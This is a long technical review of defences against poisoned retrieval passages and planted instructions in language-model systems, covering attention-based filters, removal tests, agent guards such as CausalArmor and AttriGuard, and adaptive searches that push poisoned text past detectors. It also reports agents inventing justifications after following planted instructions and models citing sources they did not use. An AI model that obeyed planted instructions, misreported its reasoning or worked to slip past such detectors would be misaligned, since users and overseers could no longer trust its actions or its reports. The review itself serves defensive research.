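In one of their examples, the question is how many of the six planned central towers of the Sagrada Família are complete. The correct answer was 5, but a poisoned passage led Llama 2 to answer 3. Tokens such as "3", "of" and "6" in that passage each got more attention than many honest passages did in total. Across the main question sets, the most attended token in a poisoned passage got about 2.6 to 6 times as much attention as the most attended token in an honest one.

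This fits another assumption Choudhary and colleagues make, that a poisoned passage contains words that state or strongly imply the false answer. The filter may partly be detecting a match between those words and the answer. That would help explain why it works on GPT-4o with attention weights from Mistral-7B, since both models receive the same matching words. It would also limit the filter to attacks that use such words. They haven't tested it against passages meant to change an answer's style or extract private data, where there may be no false answer to match.

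A simpler method gives further reason to suspect that the filter's success depends partly on wording. As a baseline, Choudhary and colleagues removed the passage that ColBERTv2, a model that scores how relevant a text is to a question, rated highest. ColBERTv2 uses neither the answer nor the attention weights, yet this baseline reduced attack success more than the filter did in eight of nine tests with planted instructions, which repeated the user's question word for word. With false statements, it did better in only three of eighteen tests, so the filter does add something beyond relevance scores. The baseline also always removes a passage, even when none is malicious.

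Length is another possible cue. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 published tests of defences and found that many used poisoned passages with an obvious giveaway. In eight tests the passages contained the user's question verbatim, and in five they repeated their text or had an unusual length. The tests of the Attention-Variance Filter were among those five, because Choudhary and colleagues put each false statement into its passage twice. These passages averaged about 390 characters, while unpoisoned ones averaged about 190.

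As a rough calculation, if every token drew the same attention and the filter counted all tokens, a passage twice as long as each of the other nine would get 2/11 of the attention, or 18%. The variance would be about 7, too low to trigger the filter but high enough to tell the set from a perfectly even one in the distinguishing game. The results are consistent with an effect of length. Counting all tokens was the best choice of α in ten of twelve game settings with false statements. With planted instructions, which were about as long as honest passages or shorter, it was the sole best choice in only two of twelve. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the filter also caught most of the planted instructions.

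The same problem weakens a second, otherwise independent piece of evidence. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, also found that attention becomes concentrated when a set of passages includes poisoned ones. Their detector, D-SCAN, measures this concentration with entropy and other attention statistics and feeds them to a simple trained classifier. On three question sets it scored between 0.83 and 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Kumar and Sahaym found that the clean passages in Ren and colleagues' data were all 100 words long, while the poisoned ones ran from 119 to 162. Word count alone separated them with a score of 0.999, so we can't tell from D-SCAN's score how much of its success comes from detecting influence rather than length.

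Ren and colleagues also report that D-SCAN works well even when the attack fails to change the answer. They present this as an advantage, and it is one for screening. But it complicates the trace argument because it suggests that a poisoned passage can draw unusual attention without changing the answer. D-SCAN did perform better on successful attacks, so the passage's influence on the answer may contribute to the signal.

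The filter can also miss influence that reaches the answer through other passages. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) tests a defence that stops retrieved documents from attending to each other, and reports fewer successful attacks and more correct answers. This suggests that a poisoned passage affects the answer partly through the other passages, although blocking attention between documents may also help in other ways.

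Averaging attention over heads can also hide a signal. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) studied models searching hundreds of documents or more in a single context. In one layer, the document containing the answer could receive 82% of one head's attention, while six other heads spread their attention equally across the documents. With ten passages, one head at 82% and six at 10% would average about 20%, so the filter would let the passage through.

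Turning the totals into percentages also discards how much attention the passages received overall. *AttnComp* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 gave much more attention to the first token of the prompt when the retrieved documents were random and therefore irrelevant to the question. The passages together presumably mattered less in those cases, but their shares still added up to 100%. One passage could hold 40% of a very small total, and the filter would remove it even if the model had answered from memory.

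### Honest passages that hold the only answer

The third premise is the easiest to break, because a model often has to concentrate on one passage to answer well. Suppose that nine of the ten retrieved passages describe the bridge's arch, its steel and its traffic, and only passage 2 gives the year it opened. Even with no adversary, the model should draw heavily on passage 2. If that passage gets 40% of the attention, the variance is 100 and the filter removes the only evidence for the correct answer.

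Other researchers use high attention to find relevant passages, whereas the filter uses it to choose which passages to remove. *MuDAF* (2025) ranks passages by the attention they receive, and scores an attention head by whether the passages it ranks highest are the ones known to contain essential information. *AttentionRetriever* (2026) uses attention scores to find the relevant parts of long documents. High attention can't distinguish a useful passage from a poisoned one, because a poisoned passage also has to look like a good answer to the question.

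Choudhary and colleagues deal with this by assuming that at least two honest passages support the correct answer, so removing one leaves another. They acknowledge that if only a few honest passages contain the answer, those passages may attract high attention and be filtered out. If one passage gives 1932, another gives 1937 and the rest give no year, no method can identify the correct year without outside information.

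Honest passages don't always share attention evenly. In the paper's tests on clean sets of passages, the filter removed a passage from 24% of the sets on average, across two models and three question datasets. The rate was about 10% on multiple-choice questions and 36% on Natural Questions. Accuracy fell by much less, so most of these removals did little harm.

The harm was greater in some tests that used Wikipedia instead of Google Search. With α = 5, Mistral-7B's accuracy on clean Natural Questions fell from 59% to 43%, and Llama 2's fell from 46% to 34%. This may be because only one or two of the retrieved Wikipedia passages state a given fact, while a web search often returns many pages that repeat it, but Choudhary and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Counting all tokens avoided the loss for both models, but planted instructions then succeeded against Llama 2 on 45.6% of these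 questions, compared with 6.4% when α was 5.

### A trace that is too hard to find

Even if every successful attack leaves a trace, a defender may not be able to find it. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether an adversary could build an attack whose influence is present in the data but computationally infeasible to detect. Similarly, an encrypted message can contain everything needed to determine the original text, yet nobody without the key can recover that text in a reasonable time. The definition of τ-stealthy allows for this possibility because it considers only defenders with realistic computing power.

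When only one of ten passages is poisoned, leave-one-out can measure each passage's influence with just ten extra runs. But the goal of the game is to identify which set is corrupted, and a large influence isn't enough to show that, because an honest passage would also have a large influence if it were the only one that gave the year.

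## The case for removing a passage and watching the answer

Removing a passage can show whether the answer depended on it, but not whether its author was honest. Some researchers argue that only an intervention, which means changing the input and running the model again, can show what caused the answer, because citations, attention weights and gradients are by-products of answering.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a compliance assistant that cites paragraph 7 of a document for a regulatory decision. The paper argues that the citation is valid only if removing paragraph 7 changes the decision, however much attention the model gave that paragraph. It also argues that attention weights and gradients can't expose a citation the model added after the fact, because they will correlate with the answer whether or not the cited passage affected it.

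### Citations that don't match causes

Experiments on citations support this view well. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a value, such as a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false value throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model had relied on the passages if it gave the new value, and had answered from memory if it repeated the old one.

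Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of those claims had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. Checking whether the cited passage supported the claim didn't help tell the two apart. On Qwen2.5-7B, an automatic checker gave claims from memory a higher average support score than claims from the passages (0.329 against 0.214), even though the edit had removed the claimed value from every passage.

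Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the planting test of Wallat and colleagues on a smaller model. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. Citations moved 9% to 15% of the time on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and 3% of the time on one based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia sets, but the pooled figure is closer to one in eight. Like the 57% from Wallat and colleagues, it doesn't show how often ordinary citations are wrong.

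*ProvenAI* (2026) scores three things separately: whether the answer is correct, whether the citations point to the right documents, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) found that an adversary can make the cited source differ from the one that drove the answer. For the paper's main attack on one small model, a removal check caught 46% of such cases at a 15% false positive rate.

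Asking the model to explain itself is no safer. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AttriGuard* that an agent that has followed a planted instruction may also invent a justification for what it did.

### Why a removal score is hard to lower

Suppose passage 7 is the sole cause of the answer "1937", so the model gives that answer with the passage and "1932" without it. An adversary can hide the passage's influence from an attention tool by wording the passage to work through a route the tool doesn't count, such as the tokens of the question. A removal test covers every route, because removed text can't affect the answer through any of them.

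The adversary needs the probability of "1937" to be high with passage 7 in place. They can't affect the probability without it if they planted only one passage, because that run contains nothing they wrote. If the attack has to raise the probability of "1937" to at least 0.50, then

influence of passage 7 ≥ log(0.50 / probability of "1937" without passage 7)

| Probability of "1937" without passage 7 | Smallest possible influence |
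|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.22 |
| 0.10 | 1.61 |
| 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 0.46 | 0.08 |

An adversary cannot get around this limit by rewording the passage. They can only choose a question for which the false answer was already likely, and the low score is then accurate because the passage contributed little. The limit no longer applies when two planted passages could each produce the answer.

Wang and colleagues make a similar argument for TracLLM and back it with a proof for two idealised cases. In one, the model gives the answer exactly when all the responsible texts are present, and in the other, exactly when at least one is. In both cases, the responsible texts have equal Shapley values and every other text has zero. The search therefore never discards a responsible text, provided it can name at least as many texts as are responsible. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to write a text that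 is both effective and untraceable. But a real model's probability of giving the answer changes by degrees, and the tool estimates Shapley values from a sample of text orderings, so the proof makes the conclusion plausible but does not establish it.

Removal does much worse at telling whether a claim came from the passages or from memory. When Abbas and colleagues tested leave-one-out scores on this task, the scores reached only 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best approach compared the model's probabilities at the exact token in dispute with and without the entire context, and averaged 0.79. Abbas and colleagues judged even that too inaccurate to act on, because it measures whether the model had the information stored rather than whether the answer drew on it.

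This is a serious problem when tracing the source of an ordinary, correct answer. It matters less when searching for poisoned passages, because a model rarely has the adversary's false answer in memory. When it does, it would have answered wrongly without the passage too.

### Comparing outside text with the user's request

CausalArmor, Kim and colleagues' tool for protecting AI agents, uses leave-one-out scores to decide when to intervene. It assumes that an agent's important actions should follow mainly from the user's request. When a planted instruction causes an action, removing the user's request changes the action's probability only a little, while removing the text that contains the instruction changes it a lot.

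The system works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or running code. Harmless actions such as searching go ahead without a check.
2. A smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, computes the action's probability with the full context, without the user's request, and without each span of outside text in turn. A span is the output of one tool call, such as an email the agent has opened.
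3. CausalArmor turns these probabilities into influences and divides each one by the number of tokens in the agent's output, so that long and short actions are comparable.
4. It flags every span whose influence exceeds that of the user's request minus a margin τ. With the default τ of 0, a span has to outweigh the request.
5. If it flags a span, another model rewrites the span to remove instructions and keep the relevant facts. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the span, then has the agent decide again.

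Suppose an agent proposes a bank transfer in 20 tokens, with a log-probability of −4. Removing the user's request lowers the log-probability to −5, and removing a certain email lowers it to −24. The request has an influence of 1/20, or 0.05 per token, and the email has an influence of 20/20, or 1 per token. CausalArmor would clean the email before letting the agent continue.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. They used three wordings of the attack, so the table gives attack success as a range. The last column shows the time taken when there is no attack, compared with an undefended agent.

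| Agent's model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CausalArmor | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, CausalArmor | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7.1–32.5% | 0.4–0.6% | 53.6% | 56.3% | 1.30× |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 2.3–19.0% | 0–0.5% | 89.4% | 82.5% | 1.27× |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 5.1–8.9% | 0–0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% | 1.22× |

Attacks almost never succeeded against CausalArmor. Under attack, an agent using it took 1.4 to 2 times as long as an undefended agent because CausalArmor had to clean text more often. Kim and colleagues say that the defended agent is nearly as useful as an undefended one, but on the two stronger models its completion rate for ordinary tasks was six to seven percentage points lower.

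PromptArmor, which cleans outside text without first measuring influence, was about as secure as CausalArmor, holding attack success to 0.6% or less. But it took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as an undefended agent on ordinary tasks, and it completed fewer of them than CausalArmor on all three models. The removal test therefore helps mainly by letting the system skip cleaning when it isn't needed. Since attack success depends on both the test and the cleaning, these figures don't show how often the test picked the right span.

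Blanking out the agent's reasoning also reduced average attack success from 1.75% to 0.29%. The agent may already have copied a planted instruction into its plan, and cleaning the original text doesn't remove the copy. The same copying could make a removal score too low, because removing an email leaves in place what the agent wrote after reading it.

Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that an attack succeeds:

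chance of success ≤ *T* × *M* × e^−(β + γ)

Here *T* is the number of steps the agent takes and *M* is the number of harmful actions available. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the authorised action once the suspect text is gone, and γ measures how much the cleaned text favours that action over harmful ones. With ten steps, five harmful actions and β + γ = 8, the limit is 1.7%. With β + γ = 3, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes, without showing, that the cleaning works.

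The comparison with the user's request doesn't carry over to answering questions from documents. An email shouldn't decide whether an agent transfers money, but a passage that says when a bridge opened should strongly influence the answer to a question about that date.

### A second check that removes nothing

Since removal is slow, an obvious shortcut is to pick out suspect passages with a score that is quick to compute, then test only those by removal. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind R2ET, describe a similar two-stage tool called TRACE in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*. However, both of its stages use gradients, and neither removes anything.

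TRACE runs before the model answers. It takes a fixed opening phrase, "Yes, the answer is:", and computes how sensitive the phrase's probability is to each token in the retrieved passages. After discarding punctuation, common words and words from the question, it keeps the five highest-scoring tokens in each passage and joins neighbouring ones into phrases. It then flags as suspicious any phrase that recurs in enough passages.

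In the second stage, TRACE recomputes gradients using the suspect phrase instead of the fixed one. If the same high-scoring tokens recur across enough passages, it raises an alarm. The recurring tokens often reveal the adversary's chosen answer, which TRACE doesn't need as input.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE with five retrieved passages per question, after planting five poisoned ones in the collection. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of attacks on three models. It took about one second per question on two of them and nine seconds on the third, while RAGForensics took 5 to 17 seconds. That comparison leaves out false alarms, which matter at such a sensitive setting. At a more balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks on average and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions.

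TRACE detects agreement between passages, but honest passages agree too. In 17 clean sets where at least three passages supported the correct answer, Chen and colleagues found a false alarm rate of 39%. In the bridge example, TRACE might well flag "1932", which nine passages repeat, and miss "1937", which appears in only one. Chen and colleagues say that a single poisoned passage is outside the tool's tested scope. They recommend using it for initial screening and then investigating whatever it flags, which could be done with a removal test.

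### Does removal create unusual inputs?

A common objection to removal tests is that they show how a model behaves on altered inputs, which may differ from how it behaves on real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, turned this difference into an attack. LIME, on which ContextCite builds, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, both explain a prediction by altering the input many times and watching the output. LIME adds random noise to the numbers in a record, for instance, and the results often look unlike any real record. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise altered records and built it into a two-part classifier:

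prediction = biased classifier's output, if the record looks real
prediction = harmless classifier's output, if the record looks altered

One test used the records of 6,172 criminal defendants. The biased part of the classifier predicted who would reoffend from race alone, while the harmless part used a feature unrelated to race. The combined classifier made the same predictions as the biased part on every real record in the test set, yet LIME ranked the unrelated feature first for all of them. The deception worked less well on SHAP, which ranked the unrelated feature first for 84% of records, and the combined classifier matched the biased part on only 91%.

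Slack and colleagues assumed an adversary who supplies the model, such as a company hiding discrimination from a regulator. Someone who can only write a retrieved passage therefore can't carry out this attack, just as they can't manipulate the gradients in BERT. Both attacks matter only if an operator downloads a model that someone has tampered with.

An input with one passage missing is also much less unusual than a record full of noise, because nine passages about a bridge look like any other set of search results. This objection applies more strongly to ContextCite, which normally removes about half of the sentences at once and may leave a "he" or "it" with nothing to refer to.

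Even a model that nobody has tampered with can react to a test. When Abbas and colleagues replaced values in the passages, about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's answers gave the false value but also included the original and a warning that the source seemed wrong. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases for every other model they tested. They edited passages rather than removing them, and a false date is easier to detect than a missing passage. But if larger models are better at detecting edits, tests that rely on edits may become harder to interpret.

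### What should take the passage's place?

Deleting passage 3 also shortens the prompt and moves passages 4 to 10 up one place, and either change could affect the answer. Comparing the removals with one another partly solves this problem. In the bridge example, each removal shortens the prompt by a similar amount. If removing passage 7 changes the log-probability of "1937" by 3.7 and removing any honest passage changes it by less than 0.2, prompt length is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

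Khan and Bhuyan show that a test can mislead without such a comparison. In one experiment, they planted words in a passage that the model was already citing for a different sentence. The model had cited the passage 100% of the time before the change and cited it 79% to 90% of the time afterward, so the planted words made citations less frequent. The later rate alone would make it look as if the words had strongly encouraged the model to cite the passage.

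An operator could also replace the removed passage with an unrelated one, which keeps the order and roughly the length. Khan and Bhuyan swapped in passages from other questions as a control, and models cited them in only 17 of 7,625 cases. This suggests the filler is mostly harmless, although an uncited passage can still influence an answer.

Replacing one value inside the passage, as Abbas and colleagues did, disturbs the prompt even less, but the result depends on the replacement. Qwen2.5-7B appeared to answer from memory 4.6% of the time when they moved dates by two to five years, 8.2% when they moved them by 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The model was apparently less likely to use an implausible date. An early version of their procedure also left passage titles unedited, which roughly doubled the measured rates. An investigator also has to know which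 value matters in order to replace it.

AttriGuard, a tool for agents by He and colleagues, rewrites outside text to weaken any commands but keep the facts, because an agent often needs those facts. For example, an agent asked to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't, can't do the task without the page. After rewriting the text, AttriGuard replays the agent's earlier steps exactly, so that only the rewritten text can change the next decision. If the agent no longer chooses the proposed action, AttriGuard blocks it. The tool allows for harmless differences in wording, since a model may phrase the same action differently on a second run.

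In tests on four models and two benchmarks, no ordinary attack succeeded against AttriGuard, and the agents became about 3% less useful. Attackers who knew the defence and optimised against it succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini-2.5. But measuring influence by weakening text makes the score depend on how well the rewriting works. AttriGuard also can't help when the user has told the agent to do whatever a file says, because the file's commands are then part of the task.

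### The cost of running the model again

Leave-one-out needs one run per passage, and each run gets longer as passages are added, so the amount of text to process grows faster than the number of passages. With ten passages of 150 tokens, the model processes ten contexts of 1,350 tokens, or 13,500 in total. With fifty passages, it processes fifty contexts of 7,350 tokens, or 367,500, which is about 27 times as much text for five times as many passages. The model can reuse its calculations for the text before the missing passage, which saves roughly half of the processing.

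CausalArmor reduces the waiting time by processing all the versions in parallel. For *n* spans it needs *n* + 2 contexts: the full one, one without the user's request, and one with each span removed in turn. With enough graphics memory this takes little longer than a single run, but the total computation still grows with every span. Using a smaller model for scoring reduces the computation, but there is a limit to how small it can be. With Gemini-3-Pro as the agent, Kim and colleagues found that scoring models with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all.

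AttriGuard keeps the number of runs from growing by weakening all the outside text at once, and uses about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent. This is enough to block a bad action, but it doesn't identify which piece of text caused it. An investigator who needs to find and delete the poisoned passage still has to test passages separately or in groups.

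## Tests against adversaries who know the tool

Removing a single poisoned passage reveals its influence however it is worded, but removal is slow, and many of the faster tools use signals inside the model. Supporters and critics of those tools disagree about whether a passage can keep its effect on the answer while scoring no higher than an unpoisoned passage. If passage 7 could still produce "1937" while receiving no more attention than each of the nine passages that say 1932, an attention tool could not identify it.

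Several research teams have tested attribution tools by attacking them with a computer search. The search starts from a poisoned text, changes its tokens step by step, and keeps the changes that do the most to make the model give the false answer while keeping the tool's score for that text low. These searches used the model's weights and the tool's calculations, so they represent an unusually well-informed adversary.

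### Opposite results for two attention tools

Choudhary and colleagues attacked their own Attention-Variance Filter, which removes a passage when attention is spread too unevenly. They gave their search access to the model, the question and the exact honest passages, and set it to reduce the unevenness that the filter measures. They tested two open models on three question sets with two kinds of search, one guided by gradients and one that imitates evolution, using 20 questions in each of the twelve settings. The adversary's answer got past the filter in 10% to 35% of cases, and in 22% on average. Without the search, the same attack had succeeded against the filter about 7% of the time on average, on the full sets of 100 questions.

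In eight of Choudhary and colleagues' twelve settings, the adaptive attacks succeeded more often against the filter than the original attack had without it. This contradicts their claim that adaptive attacks still succeeded less often than attacks on an undefended system. However, the comparison is unfair to the filter, because the researchers favoured questions on which the attack had already worked.

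Some settings can't have had enough questions on which the original attack had worked. With Llama 2 on Natural Questions, it had worked on only about 6% of 100 questions, so it must have failed on most of the 20 chosen. When the search failed on those too, the passage may have been unconvincing rather than too conspicuous. The success rate also understates the damage. Across the twelve settings, the model gave the correct answer 35% of the time, the adversary's answer 22% of the time and something else 43% of the time. The model presumably couldn't have answered some of the questions in that 43% anyway, but an adversary who only wanted to spoil the answer may have succeeded more than 22% of the time.

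The attack was slow. The main text of the paper gives a time of up to 10,000 seconds per question, but the average in the slowest setting was 18,617 seconds, or more than five hours on a data-centre GPU. Choudhary and colleagues call this impractical at scale, which is fair for someone who wants to corrupt thousands of answers, but five hours is not much for someone who cares about a single answer, such as whether a company's product is safe. A stronger reason to doubt that the attack is practical is that it required the exact honest passages, which someone planting a web page can only guess. The researchers also put the attack passage straight into the context, so it didn't have to be retrieved by a search.

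Wang and colleagues got the opposite result with AttnTrace, which ranks passages by the attention that their five most attended tokens receive. They took 50 questions from Natural Questions, retrieved ten clean passages for each and placed one poisoned text after them that openly instructed the model to give a false answer. The search could add 20 tokens before or after the instruction but couldn't change the instruction, and it ran for up to 10,000 steps on Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave the adversary's answer to 94% of the questions when the extra tokens came first and 98% when they came last. In all of those cases AttnTrace ranked the poisoned text first, so its precision and recall were both 1.0. Removing that text lowered the attack's success to 2%, the same as with no attack.

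Wang and colleagues also ran the search with low attention as its only aim. With the extra tokens in front, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 28%, which supports the view that hiding the text makes the attack less likely to work. With the tokens at the end, it fell only from 80% to 62%. AttnTrace still ranked the poisoned text first whenever the attack worked. In one run they plot, it was hard to push the poisoned text's average attention below 0.3 on their scale without losing the false answer, while clean texts typically scored below 0.1.

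These two results conflict less than they seem to. A poisoned passage gets past the filter if attention is fairly even across the whole set, but it gets past AttnTrace only if an honest passage outscores it. The filter keeps a passage that draws three times as much attention as each of the other nine, even though a tool that ranks passages by attention would put it first. The search against AttnTrace stalled at roughly the same level, though the two teams used different models and measured attention differently. The search against the filter could stop as soon as the variance fell below the threshold, so it didn't establish how much further the poisoned passage's share of attention could fall. Neither experiment demonstrated a passage that changed the answer while scoring like an honest one.

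### Detectors that don't name a passage

Three other tools use the model's internal signals to detect whether a text contains a planted instruction. They flag the input as a whole, so an investigator can't use them to find which passage to delete. But they too rely on attacks leaving a trace inside the model.

A planted instruction tends to draw the model's attention away from the operator's instruction. Attention Tracker computes a "focus score" for how well attention stays on the operator's instruction just before the model starts to answer. It flags inputs with a low score.

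Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, attacked it on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. They used 50 cases from a benchmark of common language tasks and 25 based on multiple-choice exam questions. These are the shares of planted instructions that Attention Tracker missed:

| Attack | Language tasks | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
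| Ordinary attack, no search | 0% | 69% |
| Search changes only the text leading into the instruction | 66% | 100% |
| Search also changes the instruction | 96% | 100% |

Every attack that escaped detection also made the model do what the attacker wanted. This is the clearest evidence that a planted text can keep its effect while a tool's score returns to the normal range. The search contributed less to the 100% figures than it seems, because the tool was already missing most ordinary attacks on those questions. The paper describes the search as lowering the focus score, which would make detection more likely, but its formula and results indicate that the search raises the score, so the wording is probably a mistake.

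Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, use a similar signal. For each attention head, they measure how the last token before the answer divides its attention:

instruction share = attention to the operator's instruction / (attention to the instruction + attention to outside text)

If an attention head gives the instruction a weight of 0.30 and the outside text 0.10, the instruction's share is 0.75. One simple classifier uses these shares to predict whether the text contains a planted instruction, and another predicts whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects an input only when both predictions are positive, because models often ignore planted instructions and finish the user's task.

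For the adaptive test, Qin and colleagues used Qwen3-8B on one task, deciding whether a text is positive or negative. They ran a gradient-guided search and an evolutionary search against each of the two classifiers, with 50 attacks in each of the four conditions. When the gradient-guided search targeted the classifier that predicts obedience, 24% of its attacks got through, compared with 0.6% of ordinary attacks. None of the 150 attacks in the other three conditions got through, although 149 of them made the undefended model obey. An attack has to fool only one of the two classifiers, so the classifier that spares harmless inputs also gives the adversary a second target.

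*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a linear classifier to detect whether a text contains an instruction, using the vector of the text's last token at one layer of the model rather than attention weights. On average in ordinary tests, it missed 1.4% of planted instructions and wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean texts. The adaptive test used 100 attacks on each of four benchmarks and a search of 100 steps. PIShield missed 2% of the attacks on one benchmark and none on the other three.

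Zou and colleagues suggest that whatever makes a planted instruction effective also makes it easier to detect. But they don't report how often the attacks still made the model obey. PIShield had also missed between 0% and 1% of ordinary attacks on the same four benchmarks, so the search may have changed very little. Because PIShield looks for instructions, there is little reason to expect it to notice a passage that only states a false date.

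### Why the results disagree

One reason is that not all the searches targeted the number that the tool uses. The search against the Attention-Variance Filter did. The search against AttnTrace lowered the average attention over all of the poisoned text's tokens, while AttnTrace scores only the top five, and does so within random subsets of the passages. The search could therefore lower the average substantially without lowering AttnTrace's score. Suppose a text has 50 tokens, of which five have an attention of 2.0 and the rest have 0.2, for an average of 0.38. If the search lowers the 45 weaker tokens to 0.02, the average falls to 0.22, but AttnTrace's score stays at 2.0. Wang and colleagues made the attack easier in one respect, by having AttnTrace read only one of the model's layers, so that the search had less attention to suppress.

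The tests also differed in how hard the attacker searched and how much text the search could change. At the weak end, *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tests a filter called RAGuard against two attacks that it describes as strong and adaptive. In one, GPT-4 paraphrased the poisoned texts, and in the other, people rewrote them by hand. Neither attack used the filter's scores to search for better text, so RAGuard's continued success is not very surprising. The number of search steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength. The search against AttnTrace had a hundred times as many steps as the one against the other filter, but it could only add 20 tokens to a fixed and very conspicuous instruction, while the search against the filter could change the passage itself. The results for Attention Tracker suggest that being able to change more of the text makes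 an attack stronger, since the missed-detection rate on language tasks rose from 66% to 96% once the search could also change the planted instruction.

The number of passages also affects how easily a poisoned text can escape detection. In the tests of the filter and AttnTrace, each poisoned text competed with nine or ten others for attention, and AttnTrace flagged only one passage. A set of fifty would contain more clean passages that might outscore the poisoned one, although AttnTrace normally flags five passages in a set of that size. Attention Tracker and BASIS don't compare passages, so an attack on them only has to bring one number, or one set of numbers, into the range that the tool treats as normal.

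AttnTrace, BASIS, PIShield and the filter were tested by their own developers. Attention Tracker was the only tool tested by an outside team, and it did worst. Three members of that team, Yupei Liu, Neil Zhenqiang Gong and Jinyuan Jia, also worked on PIShield, and Jia worked on AttnTrace. Overlapping groups using similar kinds of search therefore defeated someone else's detector almost completely but almost never defeated their own tools. They may have learned from Attention Tracker's weaknesses and built better tools. They may also have searched harder for flaws in other people's work. We can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right. Developers can find problems in their own tools, as the results for the filter and BASIS show, but a developer's failed attack is weaker evidence of a tool's robustness than an outsider's.

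### How little 20 questions establish

The highest success rate against the filter, 35%, comes from 7 successes in 20 attempts. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. The Wilson interval suits small samples and still works when there are no successes at all. For an observed rate *p* in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96, it is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

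With *p* = 0.35 and *n* = 20, this comes to (0.446 ± 0.230) / 1.192, or 18% to 57%. The same search might succeed against the filter on fewer than one question in five or on more than half of them. Here is the same calculation for the other tests:

| Tool and test | Attacks the tool missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-Variance Filter, highest of twelve settings | 7 of 20 | 18–57% |
| Attention-Variance Filter, lowest of twelve settings | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |
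| AttnTrace, extra tokens in front | 0 of 50 | 0–7% |
| Attention Tracker, language tasks, instruction changed | 48 of 50 | 87–99% |
| BASIS, hardest condition | 12 of 50 | 14–37% |
| BASIS, other three conditions together | 0 of 150 | 0–2% |
| PIShield, worst of four benchmarks | 2 of 100 | 1–7% |

The filter's intervals overlap so much that its highest and lowest results could come from the same underlying rate. The highest of twelve noisy results also tends to be too high. If the true rate were 22% in every setting, and the settings were independent, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one reached 7 out of 20 (35%) by luck. The average of 22% is therefore a better summary than the headline 35%, though it still comes from questions the researchers chose partly because the attack had worked on them.

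Sample size can't explain the whole disagreement, since the intervals for Attention Tracker and AttnTrace are nowhere near each other. The intervals also leave out the largest uncertainty. They allow for luck in which questions the researchers happened to use, but take the search as given. If *s* is the success rate of the search that the researchers ran and *a* is the success rate of the best possible adversary, all we know is that

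*s* ≤ *a*

A successful attack puts a floor under *a*. A failed attack puts a ceiling on *s* and leaves *a* wide open.

In Qin and colleagues' BASIS results, all 150 attacks across three of the four conditions failed. Those conditions alone would have put the upper limit on the success rate at about 2%, but 24% of attacks succeeded in the fourth, which used the same model, the same task and one of the same two search methods. The AttnTrace result needs the same caution. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10¹⁰² possible strings of 20 tokens. A search of 10,000 steps can try only a minute fraction of them, though gradients help it choose which ones to try.

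### What a convincing test needs

Jia and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a defence should make a "best-effort attempt" to adapt existing attacks to it. They note that many defences against adversarial examples, images altered to fool classifiers, failed soon after publication because their developers hadn't tested them properly. They also want tests to cover a wide range of tasks and planted texts. For example, SecAlign, a method that trains a model to ignore planted instructions, was tested mainly with one planted text, and its developers reported that optimised attacks never succeeded. When Jia and colleagues varied the texts, such attacks succeeded 24% and 72% of the time on two benchmarks. Adapting the attacks to SecAlign raised these rates to 46% and 88%.

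They also object to judging detectors only by AUC, the usual ranking measure, which is the probability that a tool rates a randomly chosen contaminated text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Attention Tracker had an AUC of 1.00 on the multiple-choice questions but missed 69% of the planted instructions. Its scores separated the two groups completely, but its threshold was in the wrong place. An operator has to set the threshold in advance, so a tool's missed detections and false alarms at that threshold matter more than its AUC.

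This may also help explain why other tests of Attention Tracker disagree, even without an adaptive adversary. Qin and colleagues found that its detection was almost perfect on six models. Zou and colleagues found that it missed 55% of planted instructions on average and flagged at least 98% of clean long documents.

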